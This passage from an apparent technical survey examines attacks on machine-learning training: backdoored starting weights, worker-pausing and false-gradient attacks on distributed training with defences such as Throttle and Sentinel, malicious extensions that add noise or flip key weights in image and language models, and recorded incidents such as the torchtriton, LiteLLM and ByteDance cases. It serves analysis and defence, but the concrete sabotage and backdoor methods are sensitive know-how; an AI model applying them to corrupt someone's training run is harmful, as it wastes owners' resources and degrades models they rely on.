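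The attack also requires randomly initialized weights. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model starts from trained weights, and the library randomly initializes only the new parts, such as an output layer. A single new output layer isn't enough, because the attack relies on two successive ReLU layers.

### Later work on hostile starting weights

An attacker might weaken a property of the model other than its accuracy. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) compares several standard ways of drawing starting weights. On an MNIST network, these initialisers gave similar accuracy on ordinary images, but when the researchers altered the images slightly to fool the model, the gap between the best and worst initialiser grew to around 60%. The study isn't about sabotage, but a tampered library could quietly substitute a worse initialiser. Unlike a permutation, this substitution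 would often change the distribution of the weights, so a test of their values could reveal it.

Other researchers have hidden backdoors in random weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier constructions that replace untrained weights with draws from a normal distribution with extra variance in one secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can use it to control the model's answers. Row and column means aren't a reliable way to detect this backdoor, since the extra variance needn't move any average away from zero.

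Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor such that the backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution. No test of the weights, however much computing it uses, can tell them apart much better than guessing. The backdoor lets whoever holds it find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. This harm is much narrower than that of Grosse and colleagues' attack, and it causes no drop in accuracy that the model's owner could investigate.

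It's less certain how well such backdoors survive further training by the victim. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements a theoretical design by Goldwasser and colleagues for a type of model that keeps its random first-layer weights fixed and trains only what comes after them. The experiments didn't include further training of the backdoored model.

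## Delayed and false updates when several workers train one model

An attacker who rearranges the starting weights has to get tampered code onto the victim's computer. When several workers train one model, an attacker can also damage it by delaying a worker that runs the correct code, or by joining as a worker and sending false results.

In synchronous training, the workers compute gradients on different batches from the same weights, and the program waits for all of them before it updates the model, so each step takes as long as the slowest worker. In asynchronous training, each worker reads the shared weights, computes a gradient and applies it without waiting for the others, even if they have changed the weights in the meantime. An update computed from old weights is called stale. Training usually still works because the workers run at similar speeds, so their updates are only slightly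 stale.

### What one late update can do

Suppose a model has one weight, x, and the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The gradient of this loss is x. A worker reads x = 10 and computes a gradient of 10. Applying that gradient immediately, with a step size of 0.5, would move x to 5, closer to the minimum.

Instead, an attacker pauses the worker while the others bring x down to 0. When the attacker lets the worker continue, x moves to 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5. The loss jumps from 0 to 12.5, although the gradient was correct when the worker computed it.

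The other workers can repair this if training continues. At a step size of 0.5, each update halves the distance to zero, so five updates bring x back to about −0.16. The attacker therefore has to release the worker just before training ends. Developers usually lower the step size during training, which slows this repair and helps the attacker. If the other workers' step size has fallen to 0.005, they need about 138 updates to halve the distance once.

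### Poisoning a model through the scheduler

Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) showed in *Game of Threads* that an attacker who controls only when workers run can ruin a model or push it towards a chosen class. Yuan and colleagues group this attack with their own attack on dropout and with the ordering attacks, because all of them exploit choices that training normally leaves to chance.

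*Game of Threads* considers a victim who rents a cloud machine but trains inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system can't read or change. She can verify that the enclave starts with the right code and data. But the operating system still decides when each of the enclave's threads runs, so a malicious provider can pause any worker at any point.

The paper describes three attacks.

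| Attack | What the attacker does | What causes the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Pauses a worker before the learning rate first falls and releases it at the end | An update far too large for that stage of training |
| Focused | Does the same, but pauses a worker that has just drawn a batch with too many examples of the target class | An oversized update towards that class |
| Stale-parameter | Collects many workers with such batches, lets them all read the same weights, then applies all their updates | Many small updates that take no account of one another |

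The indiscriminate and focused attacks exploit the worker's outdated copy of the learning rate and don't need an old gradient. In the experiments the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001, so a late update counted 100 times as much as the other workers' updates.

The stale-parameter attack works without changing the learning rate. In the one-weight example, suppose 30 workers all read x = 1 and each later subtracts 0.1. The weight ends at −2, whereas 30 successive updates, each computed from the current weight, would bring it to about 0.04. In a trained network, stale updates from ordinary batches point in different directions and largely cancel. Batches with too many examples of the same class make the updates point the same way.

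To find such batches, the attacker needs to know the training labels, or at least which examples share a label. The enclave hides the contents of the batch, but not which memory pages the worker loads. The attacker marks the pages that hold images of the target class as missing, and counts how often the worker causes a page fault by trying to load one. The attacker doesn't need to track pages for the PyTorch example program that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked, because it uses a fixed public seed from which anyone can calculate the batches in advance.

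Skewed batches occur by chance. With ten equal classes and batches of 64, a batch contains 6.4 images of a given class on average. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues calculate that 200 epochs should produce one or two batches with about 30% of their images from the target class. In their experiments, they lowered the learning rate after 150 epochs, which would leave the attacker about a quarter fewer such batches to choose from.

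### How much damage the delays did

The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy above 90%, then applied the malicious updates. In the indiscriminate attack, accuracy fell further with each update from the released worker. Wrecking the model completely usually took several updates, but fewer for the much smaller LeNet-5.

For the focused attack, the researchers measured how often the model predicted the target class, which should be about 10% of the time. The table shows the settings they considered practical, averaged over ten runs. In the dataset's usual numbering, the three targets are cars, cats and horses.

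| Target class | Four paused workers, batches of 128 with 20% from the target | Two paused workers, batches of 64 with 30% from the target | One paused worker, batches of 32 with 40% from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 11.1% | 32.9% | 23.1% |
| Cat | 16.7% | 26.4% | 37.3% |
| Horse | 17.3% | 36.6% | 36.4% |

These rates limit precision. If the model answers "horse" for 36.6% of the images and only 10% are horses, precision for horses is at most 27%. At least 26.6% of all its answers are then wrong, so overall accuracy is at most 73.4%. An owner who checks only accuracy would notice this attack, but not neuron separation. The attack with batches of 128 is harder to notice, because its rate of 17.3% limits precision to 58% but allows accuracy of up to 92.7%.

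A more skewed batch didn't always help the attacker. When the target class made up more than half of the batch, the results became unpredictable, possibly because training had not included such batches.

The stale-parameter attack also lowered accuracy and biased the model, but it needs far more workers. The tests used up to 1,000 for mildly skewed batches. A single ordinary machine can't run that many, though a large cluster might.

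Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attack in two separate parts. To measure the damage, they loaded a finished model and triggered the bad updates in the training code. They tested the pausing and page counting on a real enclave running a prototype that copied the program's sequence of operations but computed no gradients. They also had to add a falling learning rate to the PyTorch example, although lowering the rate during training is common practice.

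Making workers wait for one another after each epoch would stop the indiscriminate and focused attacks, as would keeping the learning rate on a central server, which several systems already do. Neither measure stops the stale-parameter attack. An owner could also save the model regularly, since the attack comes at the very end and a copy from shortly before should be undamaged.

### A worker that sends false gradients

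A paused worker still computes its gradients honestly, but an attacker who controls a worker can make it send any numbers. Suppose ten workers send gradients for one weight and the server averages them. Nine honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9. An attacker who controls the tenth can make the average −1 by sending −19, because (9 − 19)/10 = −1. The weight then moves in the wrong direction. The attacker can produce any other average in the same way.

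This only works if the server accepts numbers of any size. If it limits them to between −2 and 2, one attacker can lower the average only to 0.7, and four of the ten workers would have to be attackers to make the average negative. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on federated learning usually require control of many clients, and limits of this kind may be one reason.

The server can also replace the average with a more robust rule. The median of the ten numbers, including −19, is 1.0. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.975. For a real gradient, the server can apply either rule separately to each weight.

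When honest workers hold different data, these rules can stop the model from learning a rare class, even with no attacker. Suppose only three of ten honest workers have pictures of horses. For a weight that matters only for horses, those three send −3 and the other seven send 0. The true average is −0.9, but the median is 0, so the model never learns from the horse pictures. A trimmed mean that discards one value at each end gives −0.75, and one that discards three at each end gives 0.

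*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition under which a robust rule must keep its expected squared error below c × δ × ρ², where c is a constant, δ is the share of dishonest workers, and ρ² is a limit on the average squared difference between two honest gradients. The more the honest workers' data differ, the larger ρ² becomes, and the more error the definition allows.

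An attacker can also send false values that fall within the normal spread of the honest ones. In the attack known as ALIE ("a little is enough"), dishonest workers all send values slightly to one side of the honest average. No single value is an outlier, but together they keep shifting the model in the same direction.

### Throttle

Robust rules are harder to apply in asynchronous training because the server uses each gradient as it arrives, so it has no group of gradients from which to take a median. A dishonest worker can also flood the server with updates. Otsuka and colleagues designed Throttle to limit how much any one worker can contribute.

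Throttle divides training into rounds. With n workers, a worker's first update in a round gets the weight 1/n, and its later ones get 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where q is a setting greater than 1. The round ends once every worker has reported. The server then discards any unfinished computations and restarts all the workers from the same model. However many updates a worker sends, their total weight in a round stays below

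1/n + 1/(q − 1).

This cap still allows a single worker a lot of influence. With 20 workers and q = 1.5, a worker's first four updates have weights of 0.05, 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30, and its total weight is capped at 2.05. The first updates of all 20 workers have a combined weight of only 1, so a worker that floods the server can still outweigh them. Throttle also limits the size of each gradient, which probably accounts for much of its protection. All the runs with attackers used both measures, so their separate effects are unknown.

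Otsuka and colleagues prove a limit on the average squared length of the gradient during training, a standard measure of how close a model is to a point where it stops changing. The limit holds no matter how many updates the dishonest workers send, which is new compared with earlier proofs that assumed a bound on this. But part of it never shrinks, however long training lasts. That part is proportional to

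θ × G² × B²/(q − 1)²,

where G is the greatest possible length of an honest gradient, B is the number of dishonest workers, and θ is the number of rounds divided by the total weight of the updates. With 20 workers, five of them dishonest, and q = 1.5, θ is at least 1/41, so this part comes to at least 2.4 × G² even before the constant factor. The squared gradient can't exceed G² anyway under the proof's own assumptions. At the settings used in the experiments, then, the guarantee rules out nothing.

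The experiments are more encouraging. Otsuka and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with five dishonest workers (out of 25 according to the main text, but 20 according to the detailed settings). Throttle kept accuracy high under flooding, even when about 94% of all updates were false. It did badly against the Empire attack, in which dishonest workers send the average honest gradient multiplied by −6. Its accuracy was 59.6% and 61.5% for the two values of q tested, while two older methods reached 94.0% and 96.0%. Both older methods smooth the gradients over time, and Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding smoothing to Throttle would narrow the gap.

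Even without attackers, Throttle's final error on a simple curve-fitting problem with 40 workers was 19 to 54 times smaller than that of ordinary asynchronous training. But all workers in these experiments drew on the same dataset, so the results don't show how Throttle treats honest workers with unusual data.

Otsuka and colleagues don't consider an attacker who controls the scheduler. Their design should stop the indiscriminate and focused attacks, because the server sets the size of every step. It also limits the harm from an old gradient, because no computation continues after a restart. But a round can't end until every worker has reported, so if an attacker pauses one worker indefinitely, the others keep sending updates whose weights shrink towards zero, and training nearly stops. A dishonest worker could cause the same problem by never reporting. The published procedure has no time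 limit that would prevent this.

### Large models split between strangers

The largest models don't fit on one ordinary machine, so people who pool computers over the internet often split the model by layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. Each worker runs a few layers and passes the activations to the next worker. In the backward pass, each worker sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received. A false value early in the chain corrupts everything after it, and the server can't simply take a median of several workers' results, because each batch passes through only one worker at each stage.

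*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm such workers can do and how to catch them. Its defence, also called Sentinel, places a trusted computer between each stage and the next. This computer keeps a running average of the values that pass through. For activations, the new average at each step is 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new values. The computer then compares each worker's values with the average in four ways. The system bans a worker after five suspicious deviations, or immediately if one is extreme.

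In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights for 5,000 steps. The model had 16 stages with eight workers each, and two of the eight were dishonest. All workers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps so that the averages could settle. The table gives the final loss on held-out text.

| What dishonest workers sent | Loss without checks | Loss with Sentinel | Attackers caught |
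|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 3.82 | 3.82 | none present |
| Activations of zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients disguised as normal variation | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Gradients with 1% of the signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

A model that guessed uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. Old gradients were almost as destructive when they were 100 steps late, though they would do little harm if they were only a few steps late.

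Sentinel missed every attack that flipped the signs of gradients, probably because gradients vary around an average close to zero, so a flipped gradient is about as far from the average as a genuine one. The damage was modest. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 16% lower on average. Oddly, flipping all the signs did less harm (3.89) than flipping 1% of them.

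Sentinel was less reliable on larger models. On a model with 4 billion weights trained by 176 workers, it caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. On a model with 1.2 billion weights, it caught every worker that sent old activations, but five of every eight workers it flagged were honest.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Sentinel worked and kept their own running averages to imitate normal values. Sentinel caught all of them. But those attackers were trying to wreck the model, and they raised the loss to about 7.8 when no checks were in place. Someone who wanted to weaken the model in only one language or subject could settle for much smaller changes. The experiments measure only the overall loss, which such an attack might barely affect.

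The defence also assumes that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are dishonest. The experiments ensured this by placing exactly two dishonest workers among the eight in most stages. If a quarter of the volunteers were dishonest and the system assigned volunteers to stages at random, at least one stage would have four or more dishonest workers about 80% of the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many dishonest workers random assignment can tolerate. For 16 stages of 16 workers, it allows 19 out of 256 at 95% confidence. For 16 stages of eight, the size used in the main experiments, the formula can't guarantee an honest majority at that confidence level even with one dishonest worker.

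## Malicious code in training software: an experiment and recorded incidents

Malicious code inside the training software may be able to read and change the gradients and weights of the whole model, whereas a dishonest worker can falsify only its own share of the work. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues built such code, called AiSPY, and used it to lower the accuracy of image classifiers without altering their data. The recorded incidents are less clear examples of sabotage. Two compromised software packages stole information, and the parties to a third incident, at ByteDance, still dispute what happened.

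### Why extensions can reach the gradients

Training software has to run on processors from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and other makers. No single team can write fast code for all of them, so the software's developers let outsiders add code through extensions. An extension might supply a matrix multiplication tuned for one chip, or merge several operators into one.

Extensions work directly on the memory that holds the model's numbers because this is faster. A model with a billion weights has a billion gradients, which take up 4 GB at four bytes each. Copying them to an isolated area and back would move 8 GB at every training step, not counting the activations.

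What an extension can access depends on the software. In ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for training and running models, an extension can read and write gradients and weights between the backward pass and the weight update. PyTorch gives narrower access through hooks, functions that the framework calls at fixed points in training. In TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models, an extension receives only the inputs it has declared.

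Code that writes to a gradient is not suspicious in itself, because legitimate training programs also change gradients before the weight update. Many of them shrink unusually large gradients so that one odd batch can't change the weights too much, and training on several machines requires averaging the gradients they compute.

### What a signature on a package proves

To sign a package, the publisher computes a hash of the package file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. The user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed exactly this file.

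The signature check doesn't examine what the code does. An extension that adds noise to gradients can have a valid signature, just like one that shrinks them. Signing stops an outsider without the key from replacing the file unnoticed, but it doesn't stop a dishonest publisher, an employee who adds malicious code before signing, or someone who has stolen the key.

Reproducible builds close one of these gaps. Anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result matches the package, which exposes code added during packaging. But if the harmful line is in the source code, somebody still has to read and recognise it. Rahaman and colleagues point out that an extension can be signed and reproducibly built and still modify weights. Trusted hardware has a similar limit when it only confirms which program a machine has loaded.

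### Adding noise near the end of training

In the sabotage experiment, AiSPY adds random noise to every gradient late in the run. The stated aim is to make the final model 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate. The model's owner pays for the whole run and probably blames her settings or bad luck. The attack needs no labels and doesn't target a class, so it is a mild availability attack.

Training is noisy even without an attacker, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Suppose a model has one weight, w, whose best value is 0, and each gradient equals w plus random noise with standard deviation s. At a learning rate of η, each update removes a share η of the distance to 0 and adds a random push of η times the noise. After many updates the two effects balance, and w jitters around 0 with a variance of about

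η × s²/2.

Developers cut the learning rate late in training partly to reduce this jitter. A tenfold cut lowers the jitter's variance tenfold. If an attacker then adds noise with three times the standard deviation of the natural noise, the total noise variance rises from s² to s² + 9s² = 10s², which cancels that reduction.

As with a paused worker's late update, timing matters because later updates can repair the damage, though only slowly once the learning rate is low. Training would repair most of the damage if the noise stopped early in the run, but has no time to do so if the noise continues to the last update.

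Rahaman and colleagues give a similar explanation. Near the end of training, the true gradient is close to zero, so it is too weak to correct the noise in each update. They call the damage irreversible, but in the one-weight example it lasts only because training ends. An owner who discovered the cause could probably recover most of the lost accuracy by training further with clean software or by restarting from a copy saved before the noise began.

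### How much accuracy the noise cost

They tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have shortcuts around their layers, and VGG-16, which has none. They trained the networks from scratch on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they fine-tuned existing models on four-fifths of the validation images and tested them on the rest. The figures are averages over three seeds.

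| Dataset | Network | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Points lost | Epoch when noise began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 94.6% | 0.1 | 104 of 120 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 0.3 | 104 of 120 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 91.8% | 89.2% | 2.5 | 73 of 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.8% | 76.0% | 1.8 | 172 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 75.8% | 2.3 | 172 of 200 |
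| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 70.8% | 68.0% | 2.9 | 171 of 200 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 64.9% | 0.8 | 17 of 30 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 69.6% | 69.1% | 0.5 | 32 of 60 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 67.2% | 65.7% | 1.5 | 16 of 30 |

The average loss was 1.4 points, but only five of the nine combinations reached the intended range of 1 to 3. The two ResNets on CIFAR-10 lost almost nothing.

The noise was meant to start after the last cut in the learning rate, but it didn't always. That cut came at epoch 102 on CIFAR-10, 170 on CIFAR-100 and 25 in the 30-epoch ImageNet runs. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the noise began 29 epochs before the cut and still caused a drop of 2.5 points, the second-largest in the experiment. It also began before the cut with ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on ImageNet, although according to the paper's text it began after the cut in all the ImageNet runs. These results suggest that,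 as in the one-weight example, continuing the noise to the end of training matters more than starting it after the last cut.

Rahaman and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 resists the noise better than the smaller ResNet-18, but their figures support this only on ImageNet. ResNet-50 lost more on both CIFAR sets, but its noise setting was twice as high, so those results don't show which model is more resistant. VGG-16 lost the most on every dataset, which they attribute to its lack of shortcuts. They may be right, but the noise settings differed in that comparison too.

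Those differences also matter for a real attacker, who supposedly knows nothing about the victim's data or network and can't see the test accuracy. The researchers chose separate settings for different combinations of network and dataset, and VGG-16 on ImageNet needed a different rule for when to start. An attacker would have to guess the settings, and could easily end up reducing accuracy by only 0.1 points or by enough to prompt an investigation.

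### Would the owner notice the noise?

Rahaman and colleagues argue that the loss falls within the ordinary variation between runs, but their clean runs had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.5 points. VGG-16's loss on CIFAR-10 was about 25 times the standard deviation of its clean runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, but a gap this large would still stand out. The losses that do fall within ordinary variation, such as the 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, hardly count as damage.

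To see the gap, however, the owner needs runs with clean software to compare with, just as she would with tampered starting weights.

An owner might detect the attack more easily by logging the gradients that reach the weight update, which should jump suddenly when the noise begins. The strength of the noise equals the gradient's own spread, multiplied by a setting of 50 or 100 and by a factor that grows from 0 towards 1 as the gradient shrinks from its peak. For the ResNets on CIFAR, this factor was at least 0.45 when the noise began, so even at the lower setting the noise was more than 22 times as large as the gradient's natural spread.

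The researchers nevertheless describe the noise as indistinguishable from normal variation. They note that its standard deviation, between 0.001 and 0.03 for each weight, is far below typical gradient magnitudes early in training. That comparison is misleading if the gradient magnitude is for the whole model. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on each weight forms a vector of length about 0.001 × √11,000,000, or 3.3.

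### Destroying a few important weights

AiSPY can also wreck a model outright. During the last three epochs of training, it scores every weight by its size and its squared gradient, which roughly indicates how sensitive the loss is to that weight. When someone loads the finished model for use, AiSPY reverses the signs of the 25 highest-scoring weights.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
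|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 56.2% | 91.2% → 61.6% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% → 19.1% | 61.1% → 5.5% | 65.7% → 21.5% | not reported |
| ImageNet | 82.2% → 5.9% | 89.0% → 0.5% | 85.1% → 17.8% | 90.1% → 20.9% |

These are also averages over three runs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network built from attention layers. The paper describes ResNet-50's 0.5% accuracy on ImageNet as below chance, but random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The normal accuracies on ImageNet are much higher than in the noise experiment, perhaps because the test images differed, so the figures from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

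The same method worked on language models that judge whether text is positive or negative. Reversing the signs of 25 weights lowered BERT's accuracy from 93.1% to 49.7% and LLaMA's from 95.2% to 52.1%, about what guessing would give. Changing the exponents of only six weights, which can make a weight enormously larger or smaller, lowered their accuracy to 34.9% and 38.4%.

Changing the 25 weights does far more damage than adding noise, but the damage is easier to find and undo. Training produced a sound model, so an owner with a clean copy can compare the two weight by weight and restore the original. With noise, training never produces a sound final model, and the owner can only restore earlier copies from the same run. Strictly speaking, changing the weights isn't a training-process attack, because training only supplies the list of weights to destroy.

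### Two compromised packages that stole information

The first recorded case involved PyTorch. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software. It had the same name as a component that PyTorch's developers distributed from their own site, and the standard installer downloaded the public version instead. According to PyTorch, the risk was limited to people who installed its nightly version, an unfinished version for testing, on Linux between 25 and 30 December. Its stable versions were unaffected.

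When a program loaded the component, the malicious code collected information about the computer, including environment variables, which often contain passwords. It also took access keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then sent everything to an outside server. The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch describes theft and doesn't mention any change to a model or a training run.

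The other case is the compromise of LiteLLM, software that programs use to send requests to language models from different companies. Rahaman and colleagues date the compromise to 2024, but it happened on 24 March 2026. That date appears in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the firm that first reported the problem to PyPI.

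Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Both contained code designed to steal cloud credentials, access keys and database passwords. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in preparing releases. At the developers' request, an outside firm later checked 20 earlier versions and found no sign of tampering.

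This incident shows that attackers could run code on computers used for AI work and steal from them. LiteLLM reports no damage to a model, and its software isn't normally part of training. A thief could use stolen cloud credentials to reach machines that train models and then sabotage the training, but neither account describes such sabotage.

Signature checks might have helped in both cases. PyTorch's developers hadn't issued the fake torchtriton package, so an installer that accepted only packages signed with their key would have rejected it. The LiteLLM attackers appear to have used stolen credentials to bypass the normal release process. Requiring a signature would have stopped them only if they couldn't also get the signing key.

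Since the incident, LiteLLM has signed its container images, which bundle the program with everything it needs to run. It checked its older releases by comparing each package with the public source code and searching it for known traces of the malware. This is a better test than a signature alone, which only verifies who issued a package, but it might not find a new kind of sabotage written into the source itself.

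### What ByteDance said, and what it denied

The closest known case to training sabotage happened at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In October 2024, the company confirmed that in August it had dismissed an intern on its commercial technology team for "maliciously interfering" with model training. It said his actions hadn't affected its online business, its commercial projects or its large models.

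Rumours on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, but ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports the denial and attributes an estimate of up to $10 million to social media posts, but its headline presents $10 million in damage as fact. TechNode (2024) saw a more general security problem, because companies often give interns critical roles in projects.

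### The lawsuit and the reported ruling

In November 2024, ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. TechNode reports that he allegedly tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated its resources. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that an internal company notice mentioned a significant waste of resources. The intern denied wrongdoing at the time.

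The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that the court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of the damages ByteDance sought, and to return his internship pay. Yang (2026), writing for the news site DoNews, adds that the court treated his conduct as a breach of contract that didn't amount to a crime. ByteDance has appealed, according to ifeng Tech (2026), and as of mid-October 2026 there was no published final judgment. The reported award doesn't establish which code he changed or whether any model became less accurate.

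In October 2026, the former intern gave his account of events on a podcast, and former colleagues responded with a long document that differs considerably from it.

| Account | Period in 2024 | Interference described |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's lawsuit | June and July | Tampering with code in a research project |
| Former intern | About ten days | Stopping or freezing another intern's training jobs about five times |
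| Former colleagues | March to 30 July | Changes to data loading, weight updates and communication between machines, across two projects |

He says he was reacting to another intern who had been stopping other people's jobs. He rejects the word "poisoning" but accepts that he should face consequences for his mistake. Huxiu and the technology news site Kuai Keji (2026) warn that the colleagues' claims are one-sided. ifeng Tech looked into three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of one of the affected projects. That makes the document more likely to be authentic, but it doesn't confirm the technical claims.

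### Two of the colleagues' allegations

If the document is accurate, some of the changes were training-process attacks. One allegedly altered how a group of processors divided up the data. Normally, all the processors shuffle the examples in the same way and each takes a different part of the list, so every example appears about once per epoch. The altered code allegedly gave the processors different shuffles, so their parts would overlap, and some examples would appear several times and others not at all.

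This change alone would probably do less harm than Huxiu suggests. Huxiu reports that some examples appeared dozens of times and large amounts of data went missing. If several hundred processors each shuffled the data independently, about 37% of the examples would be missing from each epoch, but a different 37% each time. An example would have less than a 1% chance of being absent from five epochs in a row, and it would be practically impossible for one to appear dozens of times in a single epoch. The change would also make faults harder to reproduce, which could take up a lot of engineers' time. Shumailov and colleagues did much more damage by deliberately sorting the examples.

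Another alleged change occasionally reversed the weight update on some processors. If a weight is 1, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the correct update gives 0.8 and the reversed one gives 1.2. In this kind of training, each processor keeps its own copy of the model, and the copies should stay identical. After a reversed update, a processor would send gradients computed from different weights than the others, and repeated errors could ruin the run.

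The colleagues also allege that he altered PyTorch files already installed on the machines. Comparing the files' hashes with those of the official versions later could have caught such changes, provided the comparison ran from a system he couldn't alter. A signature check at installation couldn't have caught them, because the files were still genuine then.

No published ruling confirms these technical claims. The intern says he had enough access to disrupt a colleague's training, and ByteDance says the disruption wasted resources. There is no public proof of lasting damage to a finished model.

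A separate case in Beijing did lead to a conviction for destroying AI files. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an engineer who deleted models and training data to free up server space for himself. According to *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court upheld the ruling. The damage in this case is proven, but he deleted files rather than altering a training run.

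### Has anyone used the published attacks?

None of these incidents is a confirmed use of the dropout, ordering or initialisation attacks. The alleged change to ByteDance's data loading comes closest to an ordering attack, but it is unproven and would have made the order more random instead of sorting it. None of the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list is one of these attacks either. These few cases aren't a systematic survey, so they don't rule out that someone has used the attacks.

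Successful sabotage might also go unreported, because the model's owner could mistake it for an ordinary disappointing training run. Still, the package compromises suggest one reason such attacks may be rare. Attackers can use stolen passwords and access keys immediately, while sabotaging a model benefits only someone who wants that particular model to fail.

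## Checking the randomness used in training

A signature on a training package shows who issued the code, but not whether the code manipulates its random choices. An owner could check for this by examining the numbers that the random number generator produces, or how the training program uses them. Most published defences check the numbers, but the published dropout attacks leave the numbers unchanged and tamper with how the program uses them.

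### From a seed to a mask

Training programs use a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a seed and computes every later number by a fixed rule, because physical sources of randomness, such as electrical noise, are too slow to supply a whole training run.

The same seed always gives the same dropout mask. For example, a toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. If a dropout layer with a rate of 0.5 drops a unit whenever its number is below 8, the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1. A seed of 2 produces 13, 4, 7 and 6, so the mask is 1, 0, 0, 0.

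Real generators such as the Mersenne Twister and Philox have much longer sequences, but anyone who knows the seed can still compute the starting weights, the order of the batches and every dropout mask. A cryptographically secure generator also computes its output from a seed, but nobody can feasibly distinguish that output from true randomness if the seed is secret and comes from a large range. Operating systems provide such a generator and seed it from unpredictable events, such as the timing of key presses.

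An attacker who only knows the seed can predict the random choices but can't change them. Prediction can still help, as it did in the attack on asynchronous training, where a fixed public seed let the attacker predict which batches would contain many images of one class. An attacker who sets the seed can try many seeds and keep the one that produces the most harmful masks, but practically no seed would produce masks that blank every airplane.

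### What the frameworks do by default

Prabhu and colleagues surveyed 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries and found no common practice for choosing generators or seeds. These are the defaults they report for six of them.

| Framework | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on the processor, Philox on the graphics card | The operating system's randomness, but the clock and a process number on Windows |
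| TensorFlow | Philox | The operating system's randomness |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None, so the user has to supply one |
| Keras | That of the framework it runs on | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TF.Keras | TensorFlow's | A number between 1 and 1 billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | The operating system's randomness |

(The paper's text limits PyTorch's exception to 32-bit Windows, but its table lists Windows in general.)

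A clock is a poor source of seeds because an attacker can often guess roughly when a program started. TensorFlow Federated, which trains one model across many clients, takes the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock. If a client can narrow the start time to a ten-second window and the clock counts microseconds, only 10 million seeds are possible. The client can try them all, subtract the noise and learn more about the other clients' data than it should.

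Weak seeds matter less for sabotage than for attacks on privacy, because a saboteur needs to control the random choices, not just predict them.

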